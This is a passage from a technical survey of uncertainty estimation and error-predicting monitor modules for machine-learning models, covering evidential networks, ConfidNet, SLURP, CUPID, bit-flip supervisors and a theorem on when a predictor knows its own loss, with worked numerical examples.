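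Jürgens and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They drew 100 training sets from one source, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the 100 predictions as a reference for what an evidential network should output. With one common type of loss and no penalty, the evidential network was almost completely certain. Adding a penalty increased its uncertainty, but it was still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. They describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training points as a whole.

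### Replies to the argument

The 2022 proofs cover only the losses that researchers had proposed by then, as Bengs and colleagues acknowledge. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same three researchers closed much of this gap. They proved that no loss of this type that meets either of two sets of conditions can reward an honest statement of knowledge uncertainty. A suitable loss might still exist outside those conditions, but it would have to be unusual.

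A more practical reply is that the estimates only need to rank cases correctly. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the criticism and uses evidential learning as a heuristic, with an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the estimated uncertainty from shrinking to zero. Jürgens and colleagues think ranking probably explains why evidential networks are good at detecting unusual inputs. The reply is somewhat convincing for a monitor, which also needs only a ranking if engineers choose its threshold on labelled cases.

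Tests of the ranking have given mixed results. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that when evidential methods work well on practical tasks, they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. The researchers propose adding uncertainty about the model itself, which improves the results but requires more computation. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods on problems where they could calculate the true uncertainty, and the evidential network was one of the two worst.

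The argument does not apply directly to deep ensembles, because no loss trains their disagreement, which arises from differences between the networks. Bengs and colleagues still suspect that the problem is general, since most methods have settings that directly change how much uncertainty they produce.

### Several labels for the same input

Ahdritz and colleagues obtain a guarantee by collecting richer data than one label per scan. If a large group of scans all receive a prediction of 50% and each has one label, half the labels will be "cast" whether every scan is ambiguous or half are clearly positive and half clearly negative. More data of this kind cannot distinguish the two cases if the model cannot tell the scans apart.

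If two doctors label each scan independently, how often they disagree shows whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. They disagree on half the scans if every scan is ambiguous and on none if every scan is clear. For an equal mixture of scans whose true probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, they disagree on (0.18 + 0.50 + 0.18) ÷ 3 = 29%.

The method uses repeated labels to learn which mixture of probabilities each group contains. If the predicted mixture is right, the estimate of noise uncertainty equals the true noise uncertainty averaged over the group, with no assumptions about how the data arose. Two labels per input are enough if uncertainty is measured with a quadratic version of entropy. More labels approximate the full mixture more closely, but the number of examples required grows as the number of classes raised to the power of the number of labels. With ten classes, adding a third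 label multiplies the number of examples required by ten.

This is compatible with Bengs and colleagues' argument, because the second label supplies information that single labels lack. But the guarantee applies only to the average of a group, so a monitor still cannot identify which scans are clear. Many outcomes also happen only once, such as whether a particular patient recovers, so they have no second label.

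### Two hard cases

Disagreement fails as a signal when all the members make the same mistake. Suppose three models output 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for "cast", but the bone does not need one. The noise part is 0.14 bits and the disagreement is 0.003 bits, so neither is likely to trigger an alarm. This happened with the 138 brain scans on which all five networks agreed with the product's wrong answer.

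Wizgall and colleagues define knowledge uncertainty in a way that includes such mistakes. It is the extra error the model's prediction would have if one of the explanations still plausible given the data were true, averaged over those explanations. For squared error, this is the variance of the explanations' predictions plus the squared gap between their average and the model's prediction. If the plausible explanations predict 10 on average, with a variance of 1, and an oversimplified model predicts 13, its knowledge uncertainty is 1 + 3² = 10. Equally simple models in an ensemble could all predict about 13 and show almost no disagreement.

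Larger networks may not solve this. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes epistemic collapse, in which the estimate of uncertainty from missing knowledge vanishes as networks grow.

The other hard case is noise that a better sensor would remove. An X-ray may leave a fracture in doubt when a CT scan would show it clearly. More X-rays in the training set would not help, so by the usual definition this is noise uncertainty, even though nothing about the bone is random. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that reformulating the problem, for example by measuring additional features, can reduce noise uncertainty.

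The line between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends on which inputs the designers chose. It also depends on the model, because a more flexible model can explain the same data in more ways and so has more knowledge uncertainty. In the sensor case, a monitor could also order another measurement. High noise uncertainty is a reason to consider this, but the estimate cannot show whether any available measurement would resolve the uncertainty.

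### Whether the estimates separate in practice

On real data the two estimates often rise and fall together. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between them reached 0.91 for one model. Too little training data can also distort the noise estimate. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) examined this by comparing noise estimates from models trained on 1% of a set of about 1.2 million observations with a reference estimate from networks trained on the full set.

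A high correlation between the two estimates does not prove that a method has failed, because the true quantities may be correlated too. For instance, noisy cases are often rare in the training data. To measure how much correlation to expect, Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the answers from known functions with known noise, which gave them 312 tasks. The true noise and the true variance among plausible explanations had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The two estimates from a deep ensemble correlated at 0.36, those from dropout at 0.50 and those from the evidential network at 0.57. The two estimates from one method using decision trees correlated at 1.00, meaning they ranked the cases identically.

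The rank correlation between the 17 methods' estimates and the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for knowledge uncertainty. The two best methods use Gaussian processes, a type of model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Every method tracked the variance among explanations better than the full extra error, so they all tended to miss mistakes in the model's own prediction. The tests used simulated answers and covered only models that predict numbers.

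Some newer designs are built to keep the two estimates separate. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one set of parameters on prediction errors and another on the ambiguity of the labels. On five datasets, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. The noise estimates followed the ambiguity in the labels, while the knowledge estimates responded more to errors and to the amount of data. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) likewise reports that its knowledge estimate tracks prediction errors and its noise estimate does not.

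*HybridFlow* (2025) had the lowest correlation, or close to it, on each dataset in its own comparison. But low correlation alone is weak evidence, since two meaningless numbers would also be uncorrelated. Wizgall and colleagues found that methods ranked differently by excess correlation than by accuracy.

They also trained the methods on white wines and checked whether knowledge uncertainty was higher for red ones. One of the two Gaussian-process methods had an AUROC of 0.979, the deep ensemble 0.968 and the evidential network 0.482, slightly worse than chance. When they compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, the ensemble did best, with 0.666, and the Gaussian-process method fell to 0.534. A method can therefore measure knowledge uncertainty well within familiar data and still miss a type of unfamiliar input.

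*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* recommends starting from the task, such as deciding when to abstain, and using whichever estimators help, regardless of which kind of uncertainty they are meant to measure. This is reasonable advice for triggering an alarm, because labelled failures show which score works. A monitor that uses the split between noise and missing knowledge to decide whether to collect more data or order another measurement also needs a separate test of that split, ideally on inputs with several independent labels.

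## A separate module trained to predict errors

The methods in the previous section infer uncertainty from how several predictions vary, or from a distribution that a network outputs. Engineers can also record where the primary model succeeds and fails, and use that record to train a second network to predict which of the primary model's outputs will be wrong. ALERT did this for vision systems in 2014, using only the input image. Later modules also read the primary model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while producing an output, and the idea has spread to language models and robots.

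A module that learns to predict a primary model's mistakes needs a record of them to train on, and a good primary model provides few examples. The five networks in Fang and colleagues' monitor did not need a record of the product's mistakes because they were trained to find bleeds.

### The recipe

1. Train the primary model and freeze it, so that its outputs stay the same from then on.
2. Collect cases with known answers and run the primary model on all of them.
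3. Compute a target for each case from the output and the known answer. Common targets are right or wrong, the size of the loss, and the probability the primary model gave to the true class.
4. Choose what the module reads: the input, the primary model's activations, its output, or a combination.
5. Train the module to predict the target from what it reads.
6. Test the module on cases that neither network has seen, and compare it with the primary model's own confidence.

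The module's prediction then serves as the doubt score, with its sign reversed if a higher target value means a better output. Choosing the threshold requires more labelled cases, which should be separate from those in the final test.

The earlier example of a network that outputs 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox illustrates the choice of target. With these outputs, the network answers "cat" whatever the photograph shows, but the targets depend on the true class. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class.

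| Photograph shows | Right (1) or wrong (0) | Loss | Probability of true class | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.41 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Dog | 0 | 1.41 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Fox | 0 | 2.41 | 0.090 | 0.665 |

The highest probability would be useless as a target, because it is the same in every row and the primary model already outputs it. A right-or-wrong target separates the cat from the dog and the fox but gives those two the same value. The loss and the probability of the true class contain the same information, since each can be computed from the other. But the loss has no upper limit, so a few very confident errors can dominate training, while the probability stays between 0 and 1.

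The data a module reads affects where engineers can use it. A module that reads only the primary model's input, like ALERT, can reject a case before the primary model runs. One that reads activations can be small, because the primary model has already extracted useful features, but it needs access to that model's internals. A module that reads only the output works with a closed product, as long as the product returns more than just the answer.

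### ConfidNet

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) trains a module called ConfidNet to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If that probability is above 1/2, no other class can have more, so the classifier's answer is right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have more, so the answer is wrong. The dog in the table, for example, has 0.245, which is below 1/3.

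Between these limits, the answer can be right or wrong. With three classes, for example, an answer with a true-class probability of 0.40 is right if the other two classes have 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong if they have 0.55 and 0.05. With 100 classes, the range runs from 0.01 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, however, Corbière and colleagues found that the true-class probabilities of right and wrong answers overlapped very little. They suggest that overconfidence may explain this, because an overconfident network gives the true class little probability when it is wrong.

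In one example, ConfidNet's output separated a misread photograph of a house number from a correctly read one more clearly than the classifier's highest probability did. The classifier gave the wrong digit a probability of 0.596, a value it might also give a correct answer. The true digit's probability was at most 0.404, since the probabilities sum to 1, and ConfidNet's output was 0.449. For the correctly read image, the highest probability was 0.816 and ConfidNet's output was 0.894. The gap between the two images was therefore 0.22 using the highest probability and 0.45 using ConfidNet. Entropy after dropout averaging was almost identical for both images, at 0.787 and 0.786.

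The true value must have been lower than ConfidNet's 0.449. At run time the module doesn't have the right answer, so at best it can output the average true-class probability for images it can't distinguish, which limits what it can add.

The module consists of five fully connected layers attached to the classifier's second-to-last layer. Training minimises the squared difference between its output and the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. The researchers first train only the five new layers. They then copy the classifier's feature-extracting layers and adjust the copy to predict confidence, with dropout switched off and a lower learning rate. The original layers stay frozen, so the classifier's answers do not change.

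In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) repeated the tests and averaged the results over five runs. Besides AUROC, they report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all detection rates. A random score has an AUPR equal to the error rate, so AUPR, unlike AUROC, reflects how rare errors are.

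| Images | AUROC, highest probability | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR, highest probability | AUPR, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| House numbers | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

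The gains in AUROC are small, between 0.002 and 0.013. The gains in AUPR are larger, especially on the digits. Much of the CIFAR-100 gain comes from the second training phase, which raised AUPR from 0.713 to 0.736. But this phase doubles the computation at run time, because it gives the module its own feature extractor.

In the 2020 paper's CIFAR-100 results, dropout averaging had a lower selective risk than ConfidNet when averaged over all thresholds (101 against 108, multiplied by 1,000), although the paper claims to outperform strong baselines on every benchmark. All the images in the table are only about 30 pixels across. The 2019 paper includes one test on larger images, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene. ConfidNet had an AUROC of 0.850 there, against 0.844 for the highest probability. ConfidNet did far worse than the highest probability in Jaeger and colleagues'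 later test on wildlife photographs, which is a good reason not to generalise from the small images.

Corbière and colleagues also compared training targets and losses on CIFAR-10. AUPR was 0.499 when the module was trained to predict the probability of the true class, 0.480 when it was trained to predict whether the answer was right, and 0.440 with a loss that only rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones. They think the true-class probability helps because it contains more detail. Two correct answers with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 have different targets, so the module can learn from correct answers as well as from the few errors.

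Another target divides the probability of the true class by the highest probability. This ratio is 1 for every correct answer and less than 1 for every error. It did worse than the plain probability on CIFAR-10 (0.488) but better on the street scenes (0.514 against 0.505), where every pixel is a training case and errors are plentiful. The best target may depend on how many errors the module has to learn from.

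A module may also be used on images unlike those it was trained on. The 2020 paper uses ConfidNet to help adapt a street-scene network from labeled video-game images to unlabeled images of real streets. The module selects the network's most reliable predictions on the real images, and these become labels for retraining. Because the module had learned only from game images, the researchers added a training step that makes its confidence maps similar for both kinds of image. This step raised the retrained network's score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 47.6% to 49.0%.

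That step is reasonable for choosing training labels, but it could be dangerous in a monitor. A network probably makes more errors on real streets than on the game images it was trained on, and a monitor should show that drop in reliability.

### Changing the target and the input

Many models output numbers instead of classes, so there is no true-class probability to predict. Yu, Franchi and Aldea (2021), in *SLURP*, built a module for models that output a number for every pixel, such as the distance to each point in a photograph. Its target is the size of the error at that pixel, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

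target = tanh(λ × |prediction − truth|)

With λ = 0.5 per metre, errors of 0.5, 2 and 20 metres become training targets of 0.24, 0.76 and 1.00. This keeps a few huge errors from dominating training, but it can also hide them. Suppose one pixel is always wrong by 2 metres, and another is exact 95% of the time and wrong by 40 metres otherwise. Both have an average error of 2 metres, but their average targets are 0.76 and 0.05, so the module would learn to rate the second pixel much safer.

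SLURP takes both the photograph and the finished distance map as input. Yu and colleagues noticed that errors cluster along the edges of objects, which the map shows, and around small, distant or partly hidden objects, which may be missing from the map. A module given only the map would have no information about objects the primary model had missed.

A *discretised-error estimator* sorts errors into ranges and predicts a probability for each. With ranges of under 1 metre, 1 to 10 metres and over 10 metres, the pixel that is occasionally wrong by 40 metres would ideally get probabilities of 0.95, 0 and 0.05. A monitor could then raise an alarm whenever the probability of the last range exceeds, say, 1%. However, the estimator does not distinguish between errors within the same range.

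The error these modules predict comes partly from noise in the data and partly from what the primary model has not learned. DEUP, which Yu and colleagues describe as a related method, separates the two by subtracting an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss. Suppose the true average for an input is 10, outcomes vary around it with a variance of 4, and the primary model predicts 13. The expected squared error is 4 + 3² = 13. Subtracting the noise variance of 4 leaves 9, the part of the error that a better model could remove.

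Unlike disagreement in an ensemble, this remainder includes mistakes that all the members share. But any error in the noise estimate shifts the remainder by the same amount. If the estimate were 1 instead of 4, the remainder would be 12 instead of 9. DEUP also takes more work to set up, because it needs a primary model with a noise estimate, a second model that measures how common similar inputs are, and the module that predicts the loss.

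A *Dirichlet meta-model* takes a frozen classifier's activations as input and outputs a Dirichlet distribution, as an evidential network does. This distribution provides two kinds of uncertainty, so engineers can add evidential outputs without retraining the classifier. Bengs and colleagues' objection still applies if the module learns from single labels with the usual evidential losses. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) instead uses a Dirichlet network as the primary model and adds a module that learns the probability of the true class, as in ConfidNet.

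In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tried an extra module that detects abnormal inputs. The module learns to reconstruct the primary model's input, and the quality of the reconstruction helps determine whether the input is abnormal. It did better than the primary model's highest probability on some tasks but not all. Training the module requires no record of the primary model's errors, but its score measures how unusual an input is, not whether the output is wrong.

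Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, insert a module at one layer of a frozen network and get two scores from it. The module reads the features m at that layer and outputs an altered version m′, which then passes through the remaining layers and produces a second prediction. Training makes m′ as different as possible from m while keeping the second prediction ŷ′ close to the original ŷ:

loss = |ŷ − ŷ′| − λ|m′ − m|

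On familiar inputs, the module learns alterations that barely change the prediction. On an unfamiliar input, a similar alteration may change the prediction a lot, and the knowledge score is the size of this change. The noise score is a variance, learned with much the same loss as the variance outputs in the previous section.

The table gives AUROCs for a network trained to detect glaucoma in eye photographs and another trained on photographs of skin lesions. The last three rows show how well the scores separate the glaucoma network's usual images from those in other collections.

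| Task | Noise score | Knowledge score | Dropout averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, glaucoma | 0.870 | 0.769 | 0.768 |
| Errors, skin lesions | 0.769 | 0.855 | 0.829 |
| Unusual inputs, eye photographs with low contrast | 0.379 | 0.877 | 0.733 |
| Unusual inputs, cropped eye photographs | 0.717 | 0.978 | 0.869 |
| Unusual inputs, CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.898 | 0.887 |

Neither score is consistently better, and the noise score is worse than chance on the low-contrast photographs. The noise score was best at finding the glaucoma network's errors, and Xu and Fan conclude from this that noise is the network's main source of uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that the noise score is largely a learned error predictor, like ConfidNet. Its learned variance tracks the average squared error, whatever the cause, while the loss for the knowledge score does not use the true answers.

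These tests use real medical images, but they cover error prediction on only two collections, both classified by a small network, ResNet-18. The comparison also omits the highest softmax probability. On the skin lesions, CUPID's lead over the next-best method, an adaptive form of dropout, was only 0.009. A hospital that wanted to use CUPID would need its own labelled errors, at least to choose between the two scores.

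### Too few errors to learn from

A network that fits its training set makes few mistakes there, even if it makes many on new cases. The CIFAR-100 classifier in the ConfidNet experiments correctly classified 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out ones. A module trained on the training set would therefore learn mostly from correct, confident answers, which make the network look far more reliable than it is.

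Held-out cases give a realistic picture because the primary model has not learned their answers, but there are usually fewer of them than training cases. If researchers hold out 10% of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, the 5,000 held-out images supply about 1,700 errors, which is close to the 2,000 or so from the remaining 45,000. But if 60,000 digit images are split the same way and the classifier is right on 98% of both sets, the held-out images supply only 120 errors, compared with 1,080 from the training images.

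Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet in both ways and measured AUPR:

| Images | Highest probability, no module | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 0.473 | 0.597 | 0.382 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 0.361 | 0.455 | 0.319 |
| House numbers | 0.462 | 0.486 | 0.432 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.530 |
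| CIFAR-100 | 0.713 | 0.736 | 0.738 |

In the first three rows, the module trained on held-out data did worse than the highest probability alone. Held-out data had a slight advantage only on CIFAR-100, where there were about as many held-out errors as training errors. In these tests, the number of errors seems to matter more than how closely they resemble errors on new cases. This may not hold for a network that fits its training set perfectly, because it makes no training errors.

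A larger held-out set would supply more errors but leave less data for the primary model. Engineers can avoid this trade-off by splitting the data into ten parts and training ten copies of the model, each without one part. They then record each copy's mistakes on the part it has not seen. This gives a realistic result for every case, but it requires ten training runs, and the copies' mistakes may differ from the deployed model's.

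The alternative is to produce more errors artificially. Corbière and colleagues, who name the shortage of errors as a limitation of ConfidNet, suggest doing this by, for instance, heavily distorting the training images. Distortion can supply as many errors as the module needs, but the module may then learn to detect the distortion itself, which would help little with clear images that the primary model gets wrong. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the primary model on every distorted image and recording whether the answer is still right, instead of counting all distorted images as failures.

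### Corrupted images and a monitor that reads five layers

In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) used corrupted images to train a monitor for a ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 25.5 million parameters. The classifier was 94% accurate on CIFAR-10, so it would make only about 600 errors on 10,000 images. The monitor's training began with such natural errors and then added rotated, shifted and noisy images. Later stages added adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. In the final stage, half of the training cases were natural, 30% adversarial and 20% distorted.

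The module reads the classifier's activations at five points, from the first main stage to just before the final classification. It treats the activations at each point as a signal, like a sound recording, and summarises them in 112 numbers. Of these, 64 describe the frequencies in the signal, 32 describe patterns at several scales, found by wavelet decomposition, and 16 are statistics such as the mean and variance. A small network then processes the sequence of five summaries forwards and backwards and outputs a probability of failure. The module has 1.3 million parameters, 5% of the classifier's size.

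| Score | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.505 |
| Dropout averaging, 10 runs | 0.511 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.519 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.502 |
| Energy | 0.529 |
| ODIN, which uses temperature and small input changes | 0.557 |
| Mahalanobis distance from training activations | 0.327 |
| Five-layer module, average of three runs | 0.790 |

The three runs differed only in their random starting point, and their AUROCs were 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962. An AUROC of 0.500 is no better than chance, so one of the three runs learned nothing useful. Arunan acknowledges this instability and suggests training several modules and combining them.

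The baselines are a more serious problem. Seven established scores did about as well as chance or worse, which Arunan attributes to natural errors being much harder to detect than unusual inputs. But when Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the same thing on CIFAR-10, for a classifier with a similar error rate, the classifier's highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.93. In the ConfidNet experiments it was 0.91. Something about Arunan's classifier or test must have lowered the baselines. Only the best of the three runs improves on 0.93.

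The module's own scores are also hard to interpret. The first training stage and the test both use misclassified images from the validation set, with no description of a split. If the images overlap, the module may have memorised some of the answers.

The paper's main idea is that the frequencies in the activations change more from layer to layer when the network is about to make a mistake. The measured change averaged 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct answers, a difference of 1.9%, with a spread of about 1 in each group. If both groups are normally distributed, this would give an AUROC of only about 0.54. Removing the frequency features from the module raised its AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958 in one run, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

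All of this evidence comes from small images. A trial with a smaller network, ResNet-18, gave an AUROC of 0.519, and trials on CIFAR-100 were inconclusive. The experiments also do not show whether corrupted images helped, because Arunan varied the features and the module's design but not the training stages.

### Simulated hardware faults

Engineers can also produce failures by damaging the primary model instead of its input. In space, radiation can change one of a network's parameters by flipping a bit in the computer's memory. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) describes a supervising network trained to detect the wrong answers that result.

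The supervisor's only input is the logits. Each class tends to have a typical pattern of logits for the other classes, and the supervisor relies on this. In one example, a bit flip made a digit classifier label a handwritten 5 as a 7. For a real 7, that classifier's logit for 6 is normally the lowest, but here it was among the highest. The rest of the pattern still looked like that of a 5.

To collect training cases for the supervisor, Cano-Páez and colleagues flipped a random bit in a random parameter, ran the damaged network on an image, and recorded the logits and whether the answer was still right. Half of the cases were wrong answers from damaged networks, and the other half were right answers, split equally between damaged and intact networks. This gave 86,000 errors for each CIFAR-10 classifier and 400,000 for each ImageNet classifier. The supervisor adds about 1% or less to the number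 of parameters.

| Primary model | Images | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | ImageNet | 0.954 | 0.026 | 0.993 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.923 | 0.038 | 0.983 |
| MNASNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.942 | 0.076 | 0.982 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.937 | 0.072 | 0.981 |
| MobileNetV3 | CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.120 | 0.962 |

The paper claims more than 90% accuracy in detecting errors, which holds for four of the five models; the accuracy for MobileNetV3 is 89.7%. Unlike most results in this section, these do not depend on small images. The supervisor did best on ImageNet, possibly because 1,000 logits contain more information than ten.

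Half of the test cases were errors, a far higher share than would occur on a satellite. If faults caused one wrong answer in 1,000, there would be about 27 false alarms for every correct alarm with EfficientNetV2-S, and about 131 with MobileNetV3. The proposed response to an alarm is to reload the parameters from memory and run the image again, so a false alarm only delays a correct answer.

The supervisor learned only from images that the intact network classifies correctly, so its training included none of the network's ordinary mistakes. A later test on validation images suggests that it does not detect them well. Without any bit flips, the supervised ResNet-50 scored 81.6%. This score appears to count the supervisor's correct verdicts, because it rose to 99.6% when the researchers flipped one bit in a million, which makes the classifier itself less accurate. If so, a supervisor that never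 raised an alarm would have scored 80.9%, the share of images that ResNet-50 alone classifies correctly. For all three CIFAR-10 models, the supervisor scored below this kind of baseline, for example 87.2% against 93.2% for MobileNetV3.

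## What a module can know that the primary model does not

ConfidNet and similar modules detect some errors that the primary model's own confidence misses. Engineers could presumably use the same information to correct those errors, which would make the module unnecessary. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) largely confirm this in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* They prove that a module can predict a model's loss better than the model's own probabilities do only if those probabilities are systematically wrong for some group of cases. Finding that group also shows how to correct the probabilities.

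### The model's estimate of its own loss

The theorem covers models that output a probability p that the answer is yes (y = 1) rather than no (y = 0). With squared loss, the model's loss on a case is (y − p)². If p is the true probability, the expected loss is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The model's *self-estimate* of its loss is the loss expected if its output p is the correct probability. It can be computed from p without training a module. With squared loss, the self-estimate for an output of 0.8 is 0.16. With logarithmic loss, it is the entropy of the output. Gollakota and colleagues measure the module's error as the average squared difference between its predicted losses and the actual losses. The module's *advantage* is the self-estimate's error, measured the same way, minus the module's error.

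The possible advantage depends on what the module reads.

| Level of access | What the module reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | The model's output | The self-estimate |
| Input | The output and the model's input | SLURP |
| Internal representation | Also the model's activations | ConfidNet |
| External representation | Also features from another source | A second model's activations, or a doctor's notes |

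The primary model computes its activations from the input, so they contain no information that the input lacks. Giving them to the module only reduces the computation it has to do. An external source can contain information that no computation could extract from the input.

### Multicalibration

Ordinary calibration requires a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies over all cases together. *Multicalibration* also requires a match within each of many groups, such as patients over 60 or scans from one hospital. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that calibration alone does not guarantee a low loss, but multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups does.

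Formally, each group has a weight function c with values between −1 and 1. In the simplest case, c is 1 inside the group and 0 outside. The multicalibration error is the largest value, over all the functions in the collection, of

|average of c × (y − p)|

The functions can use whatever the module reads, so each level of access has its own version of multicalibration. When the module reads only the primary model's predictions, multicalibration is ordinary calibration.

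For example, suppose a model outputs 0.8 for 1,000 cases. The true rate is 0.5 in a subgroup of 250 and 0.9 in the other 750. The model is calibrated overall, because 800 of the 1,000 cases (125 + 675) are positive.

| | Cases | True rate | Self-estimate | Real loss | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 250 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Others | 750 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
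| All | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

In the subgroup, half the cases have a loss of 0.2² = 0.04 and half have a loss of 0.8² = 0.64, which averages 0.34. A module that reads only the output cannot find this problem, because all 1,000 outputs are the same and the self-estimate is right on average. A module that reads the input can learn to predict 0.34 for the subgroup, and the true rate q then follows from a formula for the expected loss:

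expected loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)(1 − 2p)

0.34 = 0.16 + (q − 0.8) × (−0.6), so q = 0.5

The module's output can therefore be used to correct the primary model as well as to detect the problem. Replacing the prediction of 0.8 with 0.5 in the subgroup and 0.9 elsewhere lowers the average loss from 0.16 to 0.13. The new self-estimates, 0.25 and 0.09, match the real losses, so the module no longer has an advantage.

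The theorem states this for any class of modules:

½ × best advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage)

The weight functions here are the difference between a module's prediction and the self-estimate, multiplied by 1 − 2p. On the right-hand side, the class also includes blends of each module with the self-estimate. In the example, the advantage is 0.25 × 0.18² + 0.75 × 0.06² = 0.0108. The theorem then places the multicalibration error between 0.0054 and 0.104, and its actual value is also 0.0108. Because these bounds are so far apart, the theorem gives only a rough idea of how much a module could gain from a given calibration error.

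### Why a corrected model still needs alarms

Correcting a probability does not always change the answer. If the true rate in the subgroup were 0.6, "yes" would still be the better answer, but it would be wrong 40% of the time instead of 20%. A monitor should still raise an alarm on such cases, but it can use the corrected probability as its doubt score, so a separate module is unnecessary.

The brain-scan monitor shows that a module can detect likely errors without being able to correct them reliably. Reversing the product's answer whenever any of the five networks disagreed with it would have fixed 454 errors and created 848. The disagreements are still useful because a radiologist can use them to identify scans with a higher error rate. Correction is even harder with more than two classes, since evidence against "cat" does not show whether the animal is a dog or a fox.

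A module that predicts the primary model's loss better than the model itself does not necessarily produce better alarms. It may predict better only because it corrects the model's general overconfidence, which can leave the ranking of cases unchanged.

### The blind spot at 0.5

When a model outputs 0.5, its squared loss is 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no. The self-estimate is also 0.25, so no module can predict the loss better, even if the true rate is 0.9. Gollakota and colleagues call this a blind spot. It comes from the factor 1 − 2p in the formula above, which is zero at 0.5 and small nearby. If the model outputs 0.55 and the true rate is 0.9, the probability is off by 0.35, but the expected loss differs from the self-estimate by only 0.035.

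Different losses can have blind spots at different probabilities, so Gollakota and colleagues suggest checking a model with several losses. Engineers can also train the module to predict whether the model's answer is right or wrong. If the model outputs 0.55, it answers "yes" and its self-estimated error rate is 45%. If the true rate of "yes" is 0.9, the real error rate is 10%, and the difference is large and easy to measure. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the theorem to this right-or-wrong loss.

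### Tests on credit and marketing data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the relationship on two public datasets, about credit-card defaults and bank marketing. They trained six kinds of primary model and four kinds of module, and measured calibration in 13 subgroups of one dataset and 15 of the other, based on features such as occupation, education and gender. Modules had a larger advantage when the primary model's worst subgroup had a larger calibration error. They had almost no advantage, even within individual subgroups, when the primary model was a logistic regression, a random forest or a small neural network, all of which were well calibrated.

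These results support the theorem, but they cover only yes-or-no tasks on two tables of data. Every module received the input and the output, so the experiments did not test whether internal or external representations help. The training and test cases also came from the same source, while a deployed system often handles cases from sources it was not trained on.

### When correction is not an option

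The theorem shows that a correction exists, but the people who run the monitor may not be able to apply it. A hospital, for example, cannot retrain a commercial product. If the product outputs a probability, the hospital can adjust it afterward, but the brain-scan product outputs only yes or no.

Some models also output no estimate of their own uncertainty. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of Segment Anything, which outlines objects in images and includes a module that predicts how much each outline overlaps with the true one. The outline alone may not provide this estimate, so the module can be useful even if the outlines are as good as they can be. The same applies to a model that outputs a distance for each pixel but no variance.

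A model that was multicalibrated on one hospital's scans may be wrong about certain groups at another hospital, where the data differ from the training data. A module trained on the first hospital's scans has no information about these errors. Engineers could train a new module to detect them using labelled scans from the second hospital, but they could also use the same labels to correct the primary model.

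The strongest reason to use a separate module is that it can draw on information the primary model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an X-ray model built elsewhere but also has patients' histories and doctors' observations. Suppose the subgroup with a true rate of 0.5 consists of patients with an earlier injury that does not show on the X-ray. A simple module with access to the medical record can identify these patients, which no module, however large, could do from the X-ray alone.

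### How much internal access adds

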